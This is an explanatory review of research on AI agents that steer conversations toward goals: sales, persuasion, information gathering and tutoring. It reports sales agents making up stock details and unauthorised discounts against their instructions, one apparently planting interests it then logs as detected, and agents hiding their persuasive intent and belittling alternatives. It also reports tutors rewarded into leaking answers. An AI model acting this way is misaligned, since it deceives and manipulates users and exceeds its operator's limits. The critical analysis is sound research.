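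The planner first learns to copy the strategies in human dialogues. It then practises with a second language model that simulates the user. A third model judges whether the conversation has reached its goal, and the reward is the average of ten of its judgements. Each turn that ends without success reduces the total reward by 0.1. After a conversation, training makes the planner's choices more likely if they led to a high total reward.

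When the 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the messages, PPDPP raised the success rate within eight turns from 77% to 85% in emotional support and from 69% to 84% in language tutoring. Those gains have not carried over to newer models. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.601 out of 1 in emotional support with no planner and 0.585 with PPDPP.

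### Searching through simulated replies

An agent can also rehearse before it speaks. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, adapted tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go, and used ChatGPT for every part of it. The search builds a tree whose branches are sequences of strategies. It repeats four steps:

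1. **Selection.** The program follows promising strategies through the tree while the language model writes both sides of the conversation.
2. **Expansion.** At the end of a branch, the model proposes strategies to try next.
3. **Evaluation.** The model estimates the chance of success from that point. For a charity appeal, Yu and colleagues added the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and had the model answer several times in the role of the user.
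4. **Update.** The program averages the estimate into the value of each strategy that led there.

During selection, the program picks the strategy with the highest value of

Q + c × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this strategy)

where Q is the strategy's average value so far and c controls how readily the program tries neglected options. Suppose eight rehearsals began by asking about favourite songs and averaged 0.6, and one began by naming Blackpink and scored 0.3. With c = 1, asking scores 0.6 + 3/9, or 0.93, and naming the group scores 0.3 + 3/2, or 1.8. The program therefore gives the neglected option another try. If that rehearsal scores only 0.1, the option's average falls to 0.2. When the search ends, the agent uses the strategy that the program visited most.

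A simulated user may give an unlikely reply, and a search that built on it would plan for a conversation that will probably never happen. Yu and colleagues therefore store only the strategies in the search tree and generate several versions of the messages, so that one odd reply affects the plan less.

Simulating possible conversations before choosing a message is slow. A search with five simulations took 18 seconds and brought no clear benefit. A search with 50 took over twelve minutes, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated the planned message more persuasive than an unplanned one 59% of the time. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) argues that delays like these make it impractical to simulate the user with a separate language model during a search.

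Wang and colleagues' 2025 method also searches without training, but it simulates whole conversations and learns from the best one it has found. Each possible move has a weight, and the program is more likely to choose moves with higher weights. After each round, it raises the weight of every move in the best conversation by α(1 − P), where P is the move's current probability and α sets the size of the adjustment. It lowers the weight of every alternative move by α times that move's probability. With four equally likely moves and α = 1, one adjustment raises the favoured move's probability from 25% to about 48%. An outer search repeats this process using the results of an inner one.

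Wang and colleagues report better results than PPDPP and earlier tree searches, even with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. *UP-NRPA* (2026) adds a profile of the individual user to the same kind of search. Neither method can correct for a simulated user who is easier to lead than the real one, because the search selects whatever works on the simulation.

### Assigning credit across turns

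Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation into training, so that the agent can respond quickly later. The difficulty is working out which moves contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a ten-turn conversation ends with the user happily discussing Blackpink. A question in the third turn may have led her there, or she may have been a fan all along. If training rewards all ten messages equally, it also reinforces the ones that didn't help. These errors tend to average out, but only over a large number of practice conversations.

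Even within one turn, an agent can choose a good strategy and word it badly. Ma and colleagues' method, CSTPO, separates the two. A model called the critic estimates V, the expected final reward before the agent chooses a strategy, and U, the expected reward once it has chosen the strategy but not the words. If Q is the expected reward after both choices, then:

Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

The first bracket is the credit for the strategy, and the second is the credit for the wording. Suppose V is 0.5. Choosing to ask about concerts raises the expected result to 0.7, but stiff wording lowers it to 0.6. The strategy gets +0.2 and the wording gets −0.1. A method that gave the whole turn a single score of +0.1 would have encouraged the stiff wording too.

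To make these estimates, the training program saves the simulated conversation at selected points, including the simulated user's state of mind. It returns to each point, tries two strategies with two wordings of each, and continues all four versions to the end. Because the four versions start from the same situation, differences between them reflect the agent's choices more reliably than differences between unrelated conversations.

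Ma and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 cases in each of three tasks. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, measure how much a simulated user's mood and plans improved, how often the user agreed to donate, and how good a price the agent got as a buyer.

| System | Emotional support | Donation | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no planner | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5, best of six planning methods | 0.632 | 0.450 | 0.489 |
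| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Qwen with CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| Qwen with CSTPO, credit not separated | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |

With practice, a much smaller model matched GPT-5.5. Its lead of 0.01 in donation amounts to one case in a hundred, so it does not show that the smaller model is better. Training without separating the credit made the model worse. Planning methods added little to GPT-5.5, which suggests that strong models already do much of this planning without help.

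### What the scores leave out

Researchers usually report the success rate by turn t (the share of conversations that reach the goal within t turns), the average number of turns, and a rating of smoothness or coherence. Most of the recent results come from simulated users, because testing with people is slow and expensive.

Simulated users tend to be too obliging. Deng's slides cite a finding that they accept recommendations more readily than people do, because language models tend to follow instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% for people. The paper concludes that such simulators put agents in an "easy mode".

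An agent's score also depends on which language model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. These were customer-service tasks, and the error could easily be larger when an agent is trying to lead someone, since steering depends on how much the person resists.

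The simulated person's character matters as well. *DiPS* (2026) tested eleven persuasion methods on ten simulated residents. Depending on the method, one resident, Michelle, agreed between 0% and 60% of the time, while another, Bob, agreed between 68% and 100% of the time. Each setting had only five trials, but a system's average score clearly depends on how many hard-to-persuade people the designers include.

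Simulations can still be useful for comparing systems. In Tang, Zhao and colleagues' study, success rates were almost the same in simulation and with people, although the task was to get someone to mention a word, which is easier than changing their mind. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project in which simulated users ranked assistants for mathematics tutoring and document writing much as people did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) addresses the concern that an assistant trained on an unrealistic simulator may collaborate less well with people.

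Ma and colleagues tried to make their simulated user more realistic by giving it beliefs, desires and intentions that change only when the agent tries to influence them. Stronger arguments produced larger changes. However, the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both played the user and judged the result, so the trained agent may partly have learned what works on that model. Five graduate students compared finished dialogues and preferred CSTPO to the GPT-5.5 systems on 13 of 27 measures and the GPT-5.5 systems on three, but they had not taken part in the conversations. Ma and colleagues say that studies with people must establish whether the gains carry over to real users.

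Yu and colleagues tested their tree search with people. The 40 who talked to it reported a stronger intention to donate and rated their chatbot as less manipulative than did the 35 who talked to ChatGPT without planning.

Even with more realistic simulators, the measures would not account for what the user wants. If she says she would rather talk about jazz, an agent that drops the subject of Blackpink counts as a failure, while one that leads her back to K-pop within eight turns counts as a success. Counting turns also penalises an agent for asking whether she is interested. Emotional support is a partial exception because success there means that the user feels better, but a language model usually judges whether this has happened.

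After each conversation, Tang, Zhao and colleagues told the participant what the target was and asked whether the agent had reached it and how smooth the transitions had been. They could also have asked whether the participant was glad to have been led there, but did not.

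## Selling and persuading: goals the user may not share

Researchers call dialogue non-collaborative when the agent and the user have different or conflicting goals. These goals seldom conflict completely. Two people haggling over a second-hand bicycle both want a deal, but a lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. A charity's agent may be talking to someone who would be glad to give, or to someone who cannot afford to.

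*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes selling as asymmetric persuasion, in which the agent must change the attitude of a customer who may resist. A customer who refuses may only need a better argument, or may be right that the product is not for her. An agent rewarded only for sales has no reason to distinguish these cases.

### A sales agent's hidden reasoning

SalesBot is a dataset of artificial conversations for training agents to begin with small talk and look for something to sell. In one conversation from the first version, the user mentions a car accident, discusses motorcycles with the agent, and says she likes films, video games and reading. The agent replies, "What movie do you want to play?" and then hands her over to a program that finds films.

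In *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chang and Chen (2024) tried to make such an agent less abrupt. They had a language model rewrite the small talk, pick a likely commercial interest from a list (such as films, restaurants or hotels), and gradually extend the conversation toward it. They instructed the model not to have either party state the interest outright. They then trained an agent called SalesAgent on the new conversations.

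Before each reply, SalesAgent writes a short thought that the user does not see. The thought takes one of four forms:

- The user has not hinted at anything on the list, so the agent should continue the small talk.
- The user has hinted at an interest, so the agent should steer smoothly toward it.
- The user has not changed the subject since, so the agent should stay on it.
- The user has now stated the interest explicitly.

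After the fourth thought, SalesAgent passes the user to another program that makes the booking or recommendation. The thought therefore serves as the agent's policy, and developers can read it to see why the agent changed the subject.

In one example, a user who loves to cook chats about the gym and mystery novels, then says she prefers science fiction and fantasy. In its hidden thought, the agent records that she has implicitly mentioned finding a restaurant. It asks whether she has ever been to a themed restaurant, and soon she wants to know if there are any nearby. She had shown no wish to eat out before the agent brought it up, so the agent seems to have created the interest it recorded as detected. The training data may have encouraged this, because the model that labelled the conversations had to choose a topic from the list and could not answer "none".

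Chang and Chen tested two versions of the agent on 250 conversations with simulated users, some of whom had instructions to reject particular topics. The version trained on the original data brought every conversation to a commercial task. The version trained on the new data did so 60% of the time and took longer, averaging 12.6 turns instead of 7.4. GPT-4 rated the new version's aggressiveness at 40 out of 100, compared with 73 for the original version. The study did not measure whether a person would have realised they were talking to a sales agent.

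Later studies looked at which simulated users were easiest to lead. Cheng, Chang and Chen (2025) found in *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* that SalesAgent succeeded with 83% of extraverts but only 62% of users who preferred structure and planning. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Simulation to Strategy* success rates of 61% for adults and 46% for teenagers. They then had the agent favour topics that suited the user's occupation, such as hotels for people in finance, which made its conversations shorter and more successful.

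In the second study, a conversation counted as successful if the agent concluded in its final thought that the user had shown interest. The users were also language models acting out written descriptions, so the figures may reflect stereotypes about teenagers and bankers. A company could still use the same method to adapt its approach to real customers.

### A customer-service agent that collects information

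An operator may want information from users as well as money. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProChatIP, a customer-service agent the researchers built to question customers on a company's behalf. In their example, a customer of a commodity exchange asks for the price of iron ore and why it is still rising. The agent answers, then asks whether she has been tracking ore stocks. She says that there seems to be a serious backlog and that consumption is slow. The exchange could use this information to improve its pricing.

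Unlike a clarifying question, which helps an agent answer the user better, this question doesn't help the customer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier proactive agents used initiative to help the user, while theirs is also meant to benefit the system.

A small model decides at each turn whether to ask, and a larger one writes the message. The small model first learns from 600 artificial conversations that illustrate good and bad moments to ask. It then practises on simulated users, with these rewards:

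| What the agent does | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | The user gives the information | Large reward |
| Asks | The user refuses | Penalty |
| Asks | The user ignores the question | Small penalty |
| Waits | The user had just refused | Large reward |
| Waits | The user had just ignored a question | Small reward |
| Waits again | The agent had not asked last time either | Heavy penalty |

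The last row stops the agent from learning never to ask. It also reverses the earlier rule that an agent stays silent unless speaking would be better for the user.

With GPT-4o mini writing the messages, ProChatIP got the information in 87% of simulated conversations, and users rejected or ignored 25% of its questions. A general-purpose proactive agent got it in 86%, but users rejected or ignored half its questions. Better timing can evidently make an agent less annoying even when its questions serve someone other than the user.

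However, training the agent with rewards made it pushier. On one of the two sets of test questions, the training raised the success rate from 65% to 81%, but it also raised the share of rejected questions from 21% to 35%. Satisfaction, as rated by a language model, fell from 4.15 to 3.83 out of 5. When a different model wrote the messages, satisfaction rose slightly instead.

Huang and colleagues count short conversations as a benefit to the user, but each test conversation ended as soon as the agent had its information, which a customer with more to ask would not consider efficient. Six people who tried the agents preferred ProChatIP, but that is too few to establish much. Huang and colleagues condemn using such agents to collect private data or sensitive corporate information, but the reward does nothing to discourage it.

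### Scoring agents on their sales

Su and colleagues created a benchmark, SalesLLM, that measures how well language models sell. It contains 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English, covering consumer goods and financial products such as deposits, shares and insurance. The model being tested talks to a simulated customer, who may be anything from eager to hostile. Half of the score depends on how willing to buy the customer seems at the end, and the other half on a language model's judgement of how far the deal advanced.

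In Chinese conversations with a customer played by GPT-4o, the two best models scored 6.74 out of 10 and human salespeople scored 6.33. The salespeople had at least a year's experience, and Su and colleagues describe them as junior to intermediate. All fifteen models tested are older than today's leading ones.

In one scenario, a customer wanted running shoes for marathon training. GPT-4o asked about her preferences, offered to describe some options and scored 4.2. DeepSeek-Chat asked how far she ran and on what surface, recommended a particular shoe and offered to place the order. It also said her size was in stock, although she never gives a size in the published excerpt. She agreed to buy, and DeepSeek-Chat scored 8.5.

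Su and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Chat used "beneficial hallucinations", meaning plausible details that were not in its script but benefited the seller by helping to close the deal. Some agents also offered discounts they had no authority to give, despite instructions to keep to the script.

The scoring method can reward such inventions because it gives credit when the customer's replies show progress toward a purchase, and a false claim that she believes can produce the same progress as a true one. The judge is told to mark down over-promising, but it receives only the agent's goal and the conversation, so it would have difficulty detecting an invented fact about stock or price.

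Su and colleagues also tested how customers respond when an agent contacts them again after they have declined. One customer had said she would think about buying a fitness tracker. The agent returned with a limited-time discount, then told her that other hesitant customers had ended up happy, then warned that stock was running low. She asked it to stop messaging her, and the agent's score fell from 4.74 to 3.80.

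That customer was a model trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving people. When GPT-4o played the customer, it responded politely to the same kind of pressure. A company that tested its agent only on GPT-4o might therefore see no harm in repeated follow-ups.

### Steering readers toward sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

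Each reader used one of five systems:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
- **Chat with placement:** an agent that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the same agent, with instructions to persuade readers to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the persuasive agent, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
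- **Hidden persuasion:** an agent with instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.

Afterwards, readers said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Readers also chose whether to exchange their book for a dollar, once before the researchers told them which books were sponsored and once after.

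| System | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing the search page with a chat did not by itself significantly change the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the model was instructed to persuade. They found no significant differences among the five language models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

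The agents praised sponsored books and matched them to the reader's tastes. They also played down the alternatives by attaching warnings and reservations to them, or by describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations in which the agent did more to play down the alternatives were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. This is only an association, because the agents chose their own tactics and may have tried harder with readers who were already interested. The agents rarely made outright false claims.

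Hiding its intent made the agent less persuasive, largely because it then described the other books more fairly. The agent still drew 14 percentage points more readers to sponsored books than placement did, and only 15% of its readers reported any bias.

The label and warning together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026, which weakens the comparison.

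Even so, most readers chose a sponsored book after a clear warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the agent's advice. A label identifies the sponsored book, but a reader may not realise that the agent casts doubt on the other books to help sell it. Some agents presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

It is less clear whether the persuasion left anyone worse off. Between 30% and 39% of readers kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between systems. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents created genuine conviction. However, most readers preferred the dollar whichever system they had used, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a slightly worse choice. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of readers keeping their book fell by 5 percentage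 points, which is roughly one in seven of those who had kept one.

The experiment covered one shopping session and one kind of inexpensive product. Readers were also told not to look up the books elsewhere, so the agent had less competition than it would in an ordinary purchase.

### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a general-purpose chatbot could quietly change its users' opinions. They built one with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting to know it, then used it for another eight weeks in one of three randomly assigned groups.

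The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The second group used an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to do this. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end each participant had one conversation with an agent that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

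The covert agent could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when it fit naturally. A second model checked its remarks and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues measured changes in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert agent by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

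The covert agent seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and suggested conversation topics about economics on its home page. All three groups received these features, which kept the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert agent's users had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that figure without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

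The news story and suggested topics introduced economics when the user had not, which the covert agent could not do. A company that wanted to influence its users could introduce topics in the same way, without changing its chatbot's replies.

A lack of openings explains only part of the weak effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the persuasion worked only on those extra people, its effect on each of them was:

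0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but it did not persuade them more.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. The covert agent's remarks about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Timing may also matter, since the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas days or weeks could separate a covert remark from the final survey. Earlier in the project, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their opinions initially shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, but the shift had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

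Even these brief remarks had a downside for the operator. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the study. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so some may have been more alert to bias than ordinary users.

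### Why books were easier than politics

The two experiments used different measures, so comparing them in percentage points is only rough. Instructions to persuade raised the share of readers choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points more than placement did. The overt conversation about basic income shifted hypothetical votes by 21 points, and the covert persuasion shifted them by about 1. The overt political result was therefore closer to the book result than to the covert political one.

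Part of the reason is that a shopper has already raised the subject. Every reader came to talk about books, so even the agent that hid its intent could promote a book without changing the topic. Velez and colleagues' evidence on missed openings supports this explanation, but their estimate for people who did hear the argument shows it is incomplete.

Another possibility is that a choice among similar goods is easier to change than a political opinion. Someone who likes thrillers loses little by swapping one for another, while a voter may have connected her view of basic income to other beliefs about work and taxes. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with the same agent and the same kind of conversation for both.

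The book agents also controlled much of what readers knew about their options, and readers chose a book in the same session. Participants in the political study could hear other views for weeks before the final survey. These differences may matter as much as the topic, and neither experiment separates their effects. It is also unknown whether a shopping agent would be as persuasive about a car or a pension.

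Neither experiment tested an agent that leads the conversation to its subject over several turns, as SalesAgent does. Because such an agent would not have to wait for an opening, it might reach more people than the covert political agent did, but its changes of subject might make users more suspicious.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion at the end of August and said this revenue helps pay for the free version.

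The software that chooses the advertisements runs separately from the software that writes the replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, to find possible matches. A language model also interprets the conversation and nominates advertisements. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that this model can infer what the user wants from several turns together, and that an auction follows.

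OpenAI says that it labels advertisements clearly and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertisements, to help keep them away from emotionally vulnerable people.

If the system works as OpenAI describes, it most resembles the chat with placement in the book experiment, because the model writing the answer has no instruction to promote a sponsor. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation, while Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random. Users cannot easily check whether the answers are kept separate from the advertising. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors look for political bias by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time, and the same method could be used to look for commercial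 bias.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which bring selling into the conversation itself. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. This is closer to the labelled persuasion in the book experiment, although the user has chosen to talk to the business and so has more reason to expect a sales pitch.

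How hard a sponsored agent pushes will depend on its instructions and on what its developers reward. Advertisers can already send OpenAI data about which ads led to purchases. If developers used this data as a sponsored agent's only reward, they would be training it much as the furniture shop trained its warranty bot.

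## Teaching: goals the user may endorse but resist

A good tutor behaves in some ways like the sales agents described above. It pursues a goal beyond the next message, asks questions that serve that goal, and often withholds what the student asks for. But the student should benefit if the tutor succeeds, and the tutor can usually tell her what it is doing without spoiling the lesson.

Tutors can reveal more or less of an answer. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts tutors' remarks into seven kinds. Some, such as "Can you say more?", reveal nothing. A hint narrows the possibilities, a prompt such as "So 12 divided by 4 is?" leaves the student one word or number to fill in, and an assertion states the answer. Language models often reveal answers too early because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. To train one as a tutor, developers need a reward that favours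 learning, which is hard to observe during a conversation.

### Rewarding success at the end of a lesson

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, apply reinforcement learning to a whole lesson and give the reward at the end. One language model plays the tutor and another plays a student with a maths problem. After at most 16 turns, the student model attempts the problem several times, and S is the share of attempts it gets right. Judge models then read the conversation and reject it if the tutor gave away the solution or taught unhelpfully. The reward is:

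- S, if every judge accepts the conversation
- S − λ, if any judge rejects it

The designers choose λ, the penalty for giving away the answer. Suppose giving away the answer would raise S to 0.9, while patient questioning would raise it to 0.6. With λ = 0.2, giving away the answer scores 0.7 after the penalty and is the better choice. With λ = 0.5, it scores only 0.4, so the tutor learns to ask questions.

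Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters at several penalties and tested each version on 500 new problems:

| Version | Rise in the student's success rate | Lessons in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

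With no penalty, the tutor gave away nearly every solution. A modest penalty stopped most of this and reduced the student's success only slightly. A tutor can also hold back too much. LearnLM 2.0, a tutoring model from Google, gave away under 1% of solutions but raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points.

"Success" in this study means that the student model solves the same problem straight after the lesson, with the conversation still available to read. The model's parameters never change, so it learns nothing lasting, and it can succeed by copying an answer the tutor leaked. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would test students later, on different problems. They have not tried the tutor with real students.

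### Rewarding the next correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, reward single replies instead. At each point in a set of maths lessons, they collected possible replies from human tutors and three language models, and scored each one:

score = ½ × (chance that the student's next answer is correct) + ½ × (teaching quality)

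A model trained to predict students' answers produced the first number. GPT-4o produced the second, using criteria that included accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not giving away the final answer. The researchers then trained a small model to favour the better of two replies whenever their scores differed by more than 0.1.

The trained tutor's replies had a predicted 65% chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. It scored 9.37 out of 10 for teaching quality, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

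In one example, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student mistakes her revenue for profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to calculate the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct answer was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the trained tutor's.

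The simplest way for a tutor to get a correct answer is to ask an easier question. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a student could answer a dozen such questions without planning a solution herself. The half of the score that measures teaching quality discourages the most extreme cases. Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of the tutor's questions were harder than simple arithmetic.

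The students in these lessons were again simulated, this time by GPT-3.5. Two volunteers compared replies at 50 points in the lessons and on average preferred the trained tutor's. But they hardly agreed on which replies would lead to a correct answer, so their judgement only weakly supports the prediction.

### Rewarding several qualities at once

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole lesson on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, a manageable mental load, guiding questions, encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished lesson scores zero on all eight. During training, the tutor teaches the same simulated student several times, and the program compares each lesson's score on each quality with the average across those lessons. Putting the qualities on the same scale stops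 one with widely varying scores from dominating the others.

Training raised the tutor's average score from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, as judged by a Gemini model that had no part in the training. Most of the gain came from giving away fewer answers and encouraging more reflection. In blind comparisons of lessons, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original about two-thirds of the time, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

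The reward also made lessons longer, although no part of it rewarded length. Lessons averaged 6.8 rounds before reinforcement learning and 16.7 afterwards, presumably because longer lessons gave the tutor more chances to guide and encourage. Chang and colleagues then added a length penalty that applied only between lessons of similar quality. Lessons shrank to 6.9 rounds and the overall score rose slightly, which means much of the extra conversation had added little. The students were simulated here too, and real ones might have abandoned the longer lessons early.

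### What training has and has not shown

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models, up to the end of August 2026. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching. Ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those ten tested whether people remembered what they had learned or could apply it to something new. Many of the other studies did not set out to measure learning.

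Training clearly changes how a tutor talks, but there is little evidence that people learn more from the trained versions. Simulated students can make a tutor look more effective than it is, because their confusion may be about things the underlying model can already do, or because they improve faster than people do. Adak and colleagues do describe one success for reinforcement learning with real students. In a five-month high-school trial, a learned policy chose each student's practice problems, and these students did better on an unaided final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The three projects above instead train what the tutor says.

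### Three trials with real students

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced a trial that Google DeepMind ran in Sierra Leone, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. The researchers enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes and randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

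Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. They randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice program, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils who were behind in maths used the program during remedial sessions they already had to attend. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but does not give answers.

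Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. Pupils who took part for the whole second year gained an estimated 0.14. Earlier research suggests that Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor produces similar gains, and many pupils in the comparison group used other practice software. The trial therefore measures the whole program and cannot show how much Khanmigo contributed.

Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* describes an earlier trial in Turkey, in which researchers randomly divided nearly a thousand high-school students into three groups in the 2023–24 school year. After a lesson from a teacher, one group practised without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a version designed to tutor. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutoring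 version did 127% better. On a later test without AI, the ordinary-chatbot group did 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, and the tutoring group did about the same as that group.

### Why the results differ

The gain in Sierra Leone is measured against the spread of pupils' scores, while the loss in Turkey is a percentage difference in performance, so the two are not on the same scale. The settings also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a tutor there may have added something pupils lacked.

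How students used the tutor may matter most. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the sessions and were in the room. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey could give answers, so students may have used it to get through the practice problems and learned less from them.

The results for the tutoring version in Turkey support this explanation. Its design seems to have prevented the harm, but it did not raise test scores.

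Other experiments show that students can have free access to answers without learning less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions. Those with ordinary generative AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain persisted a week later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. The gain came mainly from students with unrestricted access, not those who had to read the material first.

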